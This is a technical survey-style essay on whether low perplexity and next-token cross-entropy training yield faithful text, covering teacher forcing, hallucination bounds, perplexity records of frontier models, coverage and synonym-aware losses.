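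They tested this with strings of zeros and with the same strings ending in a one. As the strings got longer, a small model trained for the task and Google's Gemma 3 4B both responded to the two kinds almost identically. The probability of copying the final one fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two kinds converged. Under the theorem's assumptions, the gradient from the strings the model fails to copy also vanishes, so further training on them would teach it almost nothing. Those assumptions are strong, since they require zero loss on the original string. No model can reach that on ordinary prose, because people's choice of words is never fully predictable.

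Veličković and colleagues also show that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models without any averaging over long texts. Assume that each model answers yes-or-no questions and always has the same confidence $c$ in its answer. If it is right on a fraction $a$ of the questions, its loss is

$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c).$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6 nats (units of loss with natural logarithms). At that confidence, it would have to be right about 89% of the time to match the first model's loss. This is easy to fix by lowering its confidence to 0.85, which reduces its loss to 0.42 without changing any of its answers.

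### A model that writes noise 99% of the time

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, use a more drastic example to show how little a good likelihood guarantees. Let $p$ be an excellent model and $q$ one that produces only noise. Build a third model that uses $p$ for 1% of its outputs and $q$ for the rest. Its loss on a real text $x$ satisfies

$$-\log\big(0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\big)\;\le\;-\log p(x)+\log 100,$$

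because dropping the noise term can only make the probability smaller. The mixture therefore loses at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, per text, and the limit doesn't grow with the length of the text. Spread over 1,000 tokens, it would raise a perplexity of 10 to about 10.05. Spread over four tokens, it could more than triple the perplexity, so the example depends on long texts.

The inequality holds for any kind of data, although Theis and colleagues were writing about images, where the likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. A model can also produce good samples and have a poor likelihood. For example, a lookup table that returns stored training examples produces perfect samples but assigns very little probability to unseen data.

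They also explain why the noisy mixture may still be useful. People usually give a model a prompt, and a real prompt is far more probable under $p$ than under $q$. Suppose the noise is uniform over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $p$ gives each token of the prompt a probability of 0.1. Each token then multiplies the odds in favour of $p$ by 5,000. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after one token the mixture puts 98% of its weight on $p$.

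This defence depends on $q$ being recognisable as noise. If $q$ wrote fluent English and differed from $p$ only in its facts, most prompts would be about as probable under both, and the mixture would keep answering falsely. Its excess loss would still be at most 4.6 nats per text. But many texts in a corpus state facts, and a model that had up to 4.6 nats of excess loss on each would have an obvious way to lower its loss. The mixture shows that a model with low loss can answer falsely, but it gives no reason to think that training produces such a model.

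When the mixture generates text without a prompt, its first token is probably noise, which makes further noise likely. During training, the model only continues from real text, so the loss doesn't measure what it generates after a bad start of its own.

### Text that the model did not write

That blind spot comes from teacher forcing, which supplies the true preceding tokens at every step. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that critics conflate two complaints about it. One is that small errors accumulate when a model writes from its own output, and the other is that teacher forcing can fail to teach the right predictor in the first place.

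If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. This assumes that only one exact answer is right, so "put" would count as an error where the reference has "placed". It also assumes that nothing corrects the errors. But if the model predicts well at each step, a separate program can check the partial answer and go back when it finds a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore see the accumulation of errors as a failure to carry out a plan that the model may well have learned.

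Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, work out when errors must accumulate. Minimising the token losses also fits a distribution over whole texts, by the chain rule. If some model in the family under training matches the true distribution, the distance between the trained model's texts and real ones shrinks as the data grow, and the guarantee doesn't get worse for longer texts. (The measure is the Hellinger distance, which also limits how far any score of quality between 0 and 1 can fall.)

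When no model in the family can match the truth, the best available model may be only slightly off, while the error of the model that training picks can grow in proportion to the length of the text. In the worst case, every objective that adds up losses token by token has this problem. Other methods avoid it in principle, but they take far too much computation. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better, even for a simple family of models. How far real language models are from this worst case is an open question.

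Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle called the path-star task to study the failure to learn. Several paths lead away from a central node. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path that ends at the goal. Only the first step requires a choice, and the right one is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because exactly one connection leads into each node along the path.

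Teacher forcing makes it hard for the model to learn how to find a path to a goal. When predicting the third node of a path, the model receives the correct second node, so it only needs to look up the connection that leads on from it. This shortcut is known as the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing about how to reach the goal from predicting the later nodes. It can then learn the search only from the loss on the first node, which doesn't reward a partly correct search. If the search takes $l$ steps and each could use any of $C$ procedures, the model has to find the right combination among $C^l$.

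They trained a small transformer from scratch, fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 large, and trained Mamba, which has a different architecture, using up to 200,000 graphs for each. All the models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about as often as random guessing. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed the path from there to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. When the path was written in reverse, goal first, even models trained from scratch could solve the task. The researchers also tried replacing the true preceding nodes with dummy tokens, which makes the lookup impossible. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit the training data.

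Such a failure would barely raise the loss. With five paths of four nodes each, a model that guesses the first node evenly and copies the rest perfectly has a perplexity of about 1.5, yet 80% of its answers are wrong. In those answers, each node after the first follows from the one before, but the path leads to the wrong place. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories, where the author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that it will later resolve, but they did not test this.

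Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls the wider conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited. In his tests, the original task remained unlearnable even with only nine nodes, but small changes made it learnable with ordinary teacher forcing. For example, it was enough to train on paths of different lengths, or to have the question name a random node on the path instead of the last one. He attributes this to the model training on easier versions of the same search. Natural text is much more varied than the puzzle and probably contains many such easier examples, but his fixes stopped working on larger graphs.

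Changing the training objective also helps. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens. This was the only method with perfect accuracy on the hardest graphs tested, which had five paths of length five. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models that also predict their own next internal state reached close to 100% accuracy on every graph shape tried. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had models run several steps ahead internally before choosing a token, which clearly beat standard training on mazes and Sudoku.

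Standard training can still produce a model that looks ahead. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes experiments on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J in which a simple classifier could predict the next two or three tokens from the model's internal state. In particular tasks, the objective is at fault because teacher forcing can hide the need to plan, but there is only weak evidence that teacher forcing does this in ordinary prose.

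### False facts and rare facts

A model trained to match $P$ more closely would still reproduce the falsehoods in $P$. Suppose that 30% of the texts that date the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge give 1923 and the rest correctly give 1932. A model that reproduces these proportions has an expected loss of 0.61 on the date, while a model that gives the true date a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of 1.39. Cross-entropy therefore favors the model that repeats the error. Context helps somewhat, since a model can learn that some kinds of text are more reliable than others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states that later training also reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

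Their main result is that a base model will state falsehoods even if its corpus contains none. They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and turn the model into a classifier. The classifier labels a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Its test consists half of real texts and half of errors picked at random. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the share it gets wrong, the probability that the model generates an error is

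$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

To prove the inequality, let $T$ be the set of texts above the threshold. The classifier misclassifies errors inside $T$ and valid texts outside it. The share of all errors that lie in $T$ is at most the probability the model gives them, since each has probability above $1/|E|$. The total probability outside $T$ is nearly the same under the model as in the data, and $\delta$ is the difference. The model's probability outside $T$ is split between errors and valid texts, and the valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

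When nothing in the data distinguishes true statements from false ones, the classifier can do little better than guess, and the model must often be wrong. The standard example is a person whose birthday never appears in the corpus. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and no pattern in the data indicates which one is right.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many such facts are missing. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of training facts that appear once. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. Their exact bound subtracts correction terms. With 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, that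 20% becomes 18% minus $\delta$.

Cross-entropy is related to $\delta$, which measures miscalibration. As Nakkiran and colleagues argue for calibration over meanings, a model whose total probability for $T$ is off could lower its loss by multiplying the probabilities in that total by a constant and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. The size of the loss's slope with respect to that constant equals $\delta$, so training tends to bring $\delta$ close to zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated and has a high loss on a corpus that contains many birthdays.

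The journal version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), stresses that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would not invent facts. The problem stems from finite data, and cross-entropy training leads the model to guess where the data has gaps. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination changed with the novelty of the training set, as the theory predicts.

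The argument covers fewer errors than its title might suggest. In an earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) find no statistical reason for a base model to be wrong about facts that appear more than once, such as references to well-known books, or about systematic facts like sums. Models have still made such mistakes. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The related reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and got it right, so Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to V3 being a weaker model, not to a shortage of facts.

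Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach a stronger conclusion from similar premises. They prove that if a model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, then with high probability it also gives some to false ones, and that more data alone cannot prevent this. But they define a fact as any statement that the source of the corpus could produce, and they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but it excludes facts that a model can infer, such as that a newly described species of trout lives in water.

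### Whose fault is it?

The mechanisms call for different repairs, and a new training objective is only one of them.

| What goes wrong | Main fault | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A valid paraphrase lowers the score | Finite data | More references per context, or credit for synonyms |
| The average hides a decisive word | Objective | Extra weight for words that carry the meaning |
| A good likelihood coexists with mostly bad output | Objective | Scoring what the model itself writes |
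| Teacher forcing makes a shortcut available | Objective | Varied tasks, or targets further ahead |
| Errors accumulate over a long text | Objective, when the model cannot match the data | A more capable model, or checking and backtracking |
| The model repeats common falsehoods | Corpus | Cleaner data or later training |
| The model invents rare facts | Finite data | Access to sources, or credit for "I don't know" |
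| The likeliest wording has an unlikely meaning | Decoding | Choosing by meaning |

Decoding can miss the most probable meaning even when the model's predictions are perfect. Suppose somebody asks whether the library opens on Sundays, and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.4, "Yes" 0.3, "Sure" 0.2 and "Certainly" 0.1. The affirmative answers have a total probability of 0.6, but a program that always picks the single most likely answer will reply "No". It would choose an affirmative answer if it first added up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning.

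*Six misconceptions about large language models* argues that a model trained with cross-entropy learns a whole distribution, including its rare parts, so the training doesn't force it to produce the average of the internet. Critics also blame cross-entropy for bland prose, but blandness usually comes from later choices, such as always taking the most probable token or training a model to sound like a generic assistant.

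Choosing by meaning can also reduce invented facts. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, because the first of two conflicting answers was sometimes correct.

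## Do models with lower perplexity produce more faithful text?

Constructed cases, such as the generator that writes noise 99% of the time, prove that a model can have low perplexity and still produce bad output. Among real models, lower perplexity might still go with more faithful text. The evidence is mixed, and few of the measurements concern faithfulness itself. Most compare perplexity with something related to faithfulness, such as benchmark scores, the ability to define words, or a judge's rating of a passage. Some use the perplexity of held-out text, and others use the perplexity of generated text.

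### OpenAI's record

The main evidence for held-out perplexity is a record OpenAI published in November 2026. It covers 13 base models tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

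杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists some of the values for the Chinese technology site DoNews, with the abilities that Pachocki links to them:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual next token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
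| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving long-open problems in mathematics |

The differences look small for such a change in ability, possibly because the loss can't fall below the entropy of the data, which nobody knows. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable loss if the entropy of OpenAI's code is 0.6 nats per token, but only a quarter if it is 0.3. According to 杨, Pachocki lists this unknown minimum among the weaknesses of the measure.

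Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but takes about one year at the new rate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports some doubts about the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for this. OpenAI also admits that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

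Even a flawless loss curve would track capability rather than fidelity. The test measures how well a base model predicts the exact text of OpenAI's code, although two programs can do the same thing with different variable names. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it still correlates with perceived performance. Losses on code don't show whether the models' summaries became more faithful to their sources. But a model that solves open mathematical problems probably understands a news article better than GPT-3.5 did. The record is therefore indirect evidence that models with much lower loss are more *able* to preserve a text's meaning.

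### Progress at a fixed perplexity

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, in the same record, differ little in loss, although they were released almost three years apart and OpenAI's models improved a great deal in between. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026) explains that the loss measures the pretrained model, so it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

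oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives approximate losses for four OpenAI models next to their scores on a capability index:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below the reasoning models o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The same pattern appears in Anthropic's data, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

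These are selected examples. A more systematic estimate comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, who collected 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted the equation

$$\text{score}=a+b\,\ell+c\,t,$$

where $\ell$ is the log-perplexity of the base model, adjusted so that different tokenizers are comparable, and $t$ is the release date of the finished model. The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability. The equation fits the data well, with an $R^2$ of 0.90. The value of $c$, the yearly gain at a fixed perplexity, is 6.9 points. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same era, so models at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

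Roughly half of the progress therefore came without any improvement in prediction. Later training is the obvious explanation, but the date term also includes the effects of other changes over time, such as how long models reason before they answer. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models, especially if developers had to hold perplexity fixed and put all their effort into later training. The estimate hardly changed when Ivanov computed perplexity on web text or miscellaneous data instead of code. This weakens another of Ord's objections, that newer models do well on OpenAI's test because their training concentrates more on code.

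A base model's perplexity doesn't reflect the effects of later training, which are important for fidelity. During later training, a model learns to obey instructions like "use only what the article says", but it also often loses its calibration over meanings.

Conversely, a model with high perplexity can still produce faithful text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because real text contains the letter, but it could still be extremely capable. It could also be faithful, since almost any sentence with a Z can be paraphrased without one.

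### Copying errors and confidence

Veličković and colleagues make the most general argument against held-out perplexity. Their theorem that the effect of a copying error on log-perplexity vanishes as texts get longer relies on a kind of continuity. The transformers in question make almost the same predictions for two strings that differ in a small enough fraction of their positions. If such a model correctly copies a long enough string of zeros and ones, and one digit in the string is then flipped, the model still writes out the original string, including the old digit. The loss on that digit has an upper limit, so when it is divided by the length of the string, it approaches zero as the string grows.

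The theorem assumes a transformer that predicts from left to right and encodes positions in one of the usual ways. The model must always pick the likelier digit, its computed probabilities must never reach zero, and it must copy every beginning of some endless string with at least a fixed confidence. If that confidence is 99%, the log-perplexity of the failed copies need not approach zero, but it can get below any value above 0.01. The confidence requirement is less artificial for a model that picks its tokens at random, because such a model must be almost certain of each digit to copy long strings reliably. At 99.9% confidence per digit, a copy of 1,000 digits would contain an error 63% of the time.

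Results on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model, followed the predicted trends but were very noisy. Gemma counts poorly and sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its answer too early. The closest everyday case is probably a long, regular document with one unexpected entry, such as a table of payments where one figure differs from the rest. The model is nearly certain less often in ordinary prose.

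Besides the problem of averaging over long texts, perplexity can rank an overconfident model below a less accurate one. For yes-or-no questions, Veličković and colleagues draw curves of equal perplexity, which show how much accuracy a model needs at each level of confidence. For example, if a model that is right half the time goes from 60% to 80% confident, its accuracy has to reach 65% before its perplexity improves.

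An underconfident model can lower its perplexity while becoming less accurate. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time but only 60% confident, its confidence can rise to 75% and its accuracy fall to 73%, and its perplexity will still be lower than before. Selecting by perplexity would pick the version that makes more mistakes.

How often this happens depends on the test data. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy after every 100 of its 5,000 training steps. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths it had trained on, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity nearly always meant higher accuracy. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy at that length had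 one of the highest perplexities, because it was very confident even when it was wrong, and each mistake raised its perplexity sharply.

### Long contexts and rare words

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, examine a case closer to fidelity to a source, in which a model has to use information from far back in a long text. They argue that perplexity is misleading here because it averages over all tokens. Most tokens in a long document are predictable from the last few sentences, so a model can ignore everything earlier and still do well on average. They compare each token's probability given the whole text with its probability given only the recent part, and select the tokens that gain most from the distant context. Perplexity over these tokens alone had a correlation of −0.96 with performance on long-context benchmarks,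 while ordinary perplexity predicted performance poorly.

This finding partly supports cross-entropy, because the log probability of a token remains a good measure if one looks at the right tokens. Veličković and colleagues accept that the shorter list of tokens could avoid the smoothing in their theorem, but argue that the problem with confidence would remain. They also cite work by Gelberg and colleagues in which models kept a low perplexity even though they could not access the relevant information.

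Rare words are another case where the damage is concentrated in a small share of tokens. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) studied models that people compress to run on home computers. This compression stores each weight in fewer bits, about 2.6 instead of 16 in the most extreme versions. They tested 27 of these models, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, on 429 rare English words. For each word, a model had to write sentences containing it and, separately, define it in one sentence.

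After compression, small models could often still write sentences containing a word but could no longer define it. Before compression, Granite-4.0-H-1B, with about a billion parameters, correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After the strongest compression, it no longer recognised "dirge" as an English word and suggested it was a misspelling of "dire". It still used the word in every sentence requested, for example "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Among usable models, definition scores fell by 20% to 67% in those with fewer than 2 billion parameters, but barely fell in most of those with more than about 3 billion.

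Singh and colleagues also measured the perplexity of nine of the models on WikiText-2, a standard collection of held-out text. In one model it rose by 47.6%, and the model lost 43.6% of its definitions. In another it rose by 44.7%, but the model lost only 3.6%. The increases were similar, though the perplexities themselves may have been quite different. Perplexity did tend to rise more where the overall damage was worse, so a 45% increase would have given a user good reason to worry, but it wouldn't have shown whether the model could still define its words. A model that writes "dirge" without being able to define it is likely to paraphrase a sentence about a dirge badly.

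### Facts after private training

Hospitals and other holders of sensitive records may want a model that learns from their texts without memorising any one of them. Differential privacy limits how much a single training example can influence the model, usually by adding noise during training. The limit is set by a number called $\epsilon$, with smaller values giving stronger privacy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy. The articles included 231 on science and 124 on AI that were created after GPT-J's original training data ended.

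The fine-tuned models then wrote articles from the titles alone. A program split each article into single claims and checked them against the real article. These are the average percentages of supported claims:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with $\epsilon=16$ | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with $\epsilon=8$ | 31.6 | 53.5 |

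On many of the science topics, the private model with $\epsilon=16$ had a lower average perplexity than the non-private one, but its factual score was lower on average. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that perplexity, a common metric in research on private training, is not a proxy for hallucination. Similarly, with $\epsilon=8$ the training loss fell steadily, but the model ended up no more accurate on the AI articles than before fine-tuning.

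The gaps are only a few percentage points, and the one between the non-private model and $\epsilon=16$ on the AI articles was not statistically significant. Five graduate students found a larger difference when they judged whether claims in a sample of the AI articles were true and whether the source supported them. Among the better articles, the share of true claims fell from 51% without privacy to 43% with it, and the share of supported claims fell further, from 54% to 32%.

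A likely cause is that the noise flattens the model's predictions, an effect Ramesh and colleagues observed directly. A flatter distribution gives more probability to wrong names and dates, but it also reduces the heavy losses from confident mistakes. A model can therefore store facts less well without having a higher perplexity.

### Perplexity of generated text

Diffusion language models allow a cleaner test of generated text. They start from a row of blanks and fill in many at once, over several rounds, which can be much faster than writing one token at a time. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) compares two of them, MDLM and the newer DiDi-Instruct, in eight settings with different numbers of rounds and ways of sampling. DiDi-Instruct's text had the lower perplexity in all eight settings, by factors of 1.5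 to 4.7, under both of the outside models used for scoring, GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-8B.

Another language model then read the texts in groups of eight, without knowing which system had written them, and rated qualities such as coherence and substance. It rated MDLM higher in seven of the eight settings and the two systems equally in the eighth, where DiDi-Instruct had a 4.6-fold lead when scored by GPT-2 Large. It also rated MDLM's texts as more varied in all eight settings. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeats chunks of sensible sentences, and a scoring model can easily predict a passage it has just read.

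The exact ratings are uncertain because a language model judged only 40 texts per model in each setting. The texts also weren't based on a source or written to answer a question, so the ratings measure general quality. But the underlying weakness is the one Franca and Tong exploited with their list of common tokens. Researchers often report the variety of words within each text alongside perplexity to catch repetition, but Amin and colleagues prove that this second score doesn't remove the weakness. If every possible text is a point on a graph, with one score on each axis, a generator's average scores are a weighted average of those points. So the best trade-offs lie on the outer edge of the cloud of points, and every point on a straight edge is a mixture of its two ends. A generator that writes only two texts can therefore match any optimal pair of scores.

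Generated text with lower perplexity is sometimes better. Amin and colleagues also changed how MDLM samples, without retraining it, so that it picked likely tokens slightly more often. With 16 rounds, perplexity dropped from 358 to 102, and both variety and judged quality went up. All five judges they tried preferred the new sampling at every number of rounds. A drop in perplexity may be informative when researchers change one setting of one model, but lower perplexity between differently trained models can reflect a habit like repetition.

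The same change made the model's held-out loss worse in all 15 comparisons. Their explanation starts from a two-token city name. Suppose New York is the right completion 60% of the time and Los Angeles 40%. A model that fills in both blanks at once draws each token independently, so even with perfect probabilities it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" 48% of the time. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which favours the likelier token, reduces this to 43%. But the expected loss on each token rises from 0.67 to 0.69, because the predictions no longer match the data. Models that write one token at a time don't have this problem, since each token's probabilities depend on the tokens already written.

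### When loss predicts success after further training

Base models are mostly raw material for later training, so a good measure would predict how well that training turns out. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that what matters is coverage, meaning whether the model gives good answers enough probability to find them in a reasonable number of tries. If $P$ is the distribution of answers in the data and $Q$ the model's, the failure of coverage at level $N$ is

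$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim P}\!\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

the share of real answers whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of $N$ or more. Suppose the data contain one right answer to a question and the model gives it a probability of 1/8. Eight samples then have a 66% chance of including it, and a program that can recognise the right answer will pick it out. Reinforcement learning has the same requirement, because it can only reward answers that the model actually produces.

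Cross-entropy gives some guarantee of coverage. For the ratio $r=P/Q$, the quantity $\log r-1+1/r$ is never negative, grows with $r$ once $r$ is above 1, and has an average of at most $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\log N-1+1/N}.$$

For long texts this guarantee is nearly useless. An avoidable loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. With $N=1{,}000$, the bound is then 1.7, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction, though it doesn't target coverage directly, improves it more than the bound suggests. When the model family can represent the data, coverage improves faster than cross-entropy as the training data grow, and without the same dependence on length.

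The principle also explains how loss can mislead. Suppose two models answer a set of questions that each have one right answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions out of ten, and one in a million on the tenth. Model B gives it a probability of 0.2 every time. Model A has the lower loss, 1.48 against 1.61, and is far better with a single try. But with 16 tries and a reliable checker, B finds the right answer to 97% of the questions and A to only 90%. A would also have difficulty learning the remaining answers through further training, because it almost never produces them.

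The model that guesses the first step in the path-star puzzle is in B's position. Because of the shortcut, it picks the right one of five paths only 20% of the time, but 20 tries would include the right path 99% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o and o3 could have almost the same base loss but very different scores if reinforcement learning mainly trained o3 to give, on the first try, answers that the base model produced only occasionally. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

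Coverage is defined relative to the data, so a model also needs to cover the common falsehoods in its corpus. Later training can improve fidelity only if it has some way to distinguish faithful answers from the others.

### Do the two sides conflict?

They mostly concern different questions, and the size of the difference in loss matters a great deal. The gap of 0.15 nats per token between GPT-4 and OpenAI's model at 0.76 adds up to 150 nats over 1,000 tokens. A decisive word with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats, so it would take more than 30 such words to cancel the gap. An improvement that large has to be spread over many predictions. But a gap of 0.005 nats per token adds up to only 5 nats over 1,000 tokens, about the loss on one decisive word, and the model with the lower perplexity could easily be the one that gets that word wrong.

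The test data matter just as much. OpenAI compared its base models on one fixed sample of code. Similarly, Veličković and colleagues compared copies of their small transformer on strings of familiar length, where perplexity worked. Perplexity failed on unfamiliar lengths, distant context and rare words. The diffusion results don't contradict OpenAI's record, since they concern the perplexity of generated text.

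It remains unclear how much fidelity improves when held-out loss falls and everything else stays the same. One could test this by taking a series of base models with different losses, giving them identical later training, having them summarise the same articles, and checking each sentence against its source. The models in Ivanov's estimate have public weights, but each developer used different later training, so the experiment would have to start from the base models.

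## Can next-token training count paraphrases as correct?

When each context has only one reference, cross-entropy rewards a single wording. One remedy is to keep next-token training but widen the target so that other words that fit the context also get credit.

### Earlier ways to widen the target

Label smoothing, introduced in 2016, takes a fixed share of the target probability, commonly 10%, from the reference token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "phoned" and "banana" would both get a target of 0.000002 where the text has "called". Zhang and colleagues review other methods from around the same time that spread the target over whole sequences near the reference, using a similarity or reward score.

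In *Soft Alignment Objectives for Robust Adaptation of Language Generation*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and Sojka (2022) based the training target on meaning. They fine-tuned translation models on one kind of text, such as medical documents, and measured how much worse the models became on other kinds. Their TokenAlign objective gives every token in the vocabulary a target that depends on how close its embedding is to the nearest token in the reference translation. Ordinary fine-tuning raised BLEU by an average of 8.3% on the new kind of text and lowered it by 26.9% on the others. When TokenAlign was added to the ordinary loss, the gain was 8.2% and the drop was 3.3%. With label smoothing the drop was 41.9%, so it matters which tokens receive the extra probability.

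A second objective, SeqAlign, dropped teacher forcing and trained the model on its own output. It limited the damage to 1.4%, but a version with random targets still limited it to about 6%. Most of SeqAlign's protection therefore came from dropping teacher forcing. TokenAlign keeps teacher forcing, so its result is better evidence for similarity-based targets, although the ablations did not test it with random targets.

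### Adding up the probabilities of synonyms

Zhang and colleagues define a concept loss over a set $T$ of words that could stand at a given position, including the reference word $w$. The loss is $-\log S$, where $S=\sum_{t\in T}p_t$ is the total probability of the set. In the earlier example, where "called" has probability 1/8 and "phoned" and "rang" have 1/16 each, the concept loss is 2 bits, which is the part of the 3-bit ordinary loss due to the meaning class.

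At nouns, verbs and adjectives, Zhang and colleagues mix the two losses with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and they keep the ordinary loss everywhere else. The mixture can be rearranged:

$$(1-\lambda)(-\log p_w)+\lambda(-\log S)=-\log S-(1-\lambda)\log\frac{p_w}{S}.$$

The first term on the right is the loss for missing the set, and it always counts in full. The second is the loss for predicting the reference word within the set, and $\lambda$ sets the fraction of this loss to remove. For "called", the total loss is 3 bits at $\lambda=0$, 2.5 bits at $\lambda=0.5$ and 2 bits at $\lambda=1$.

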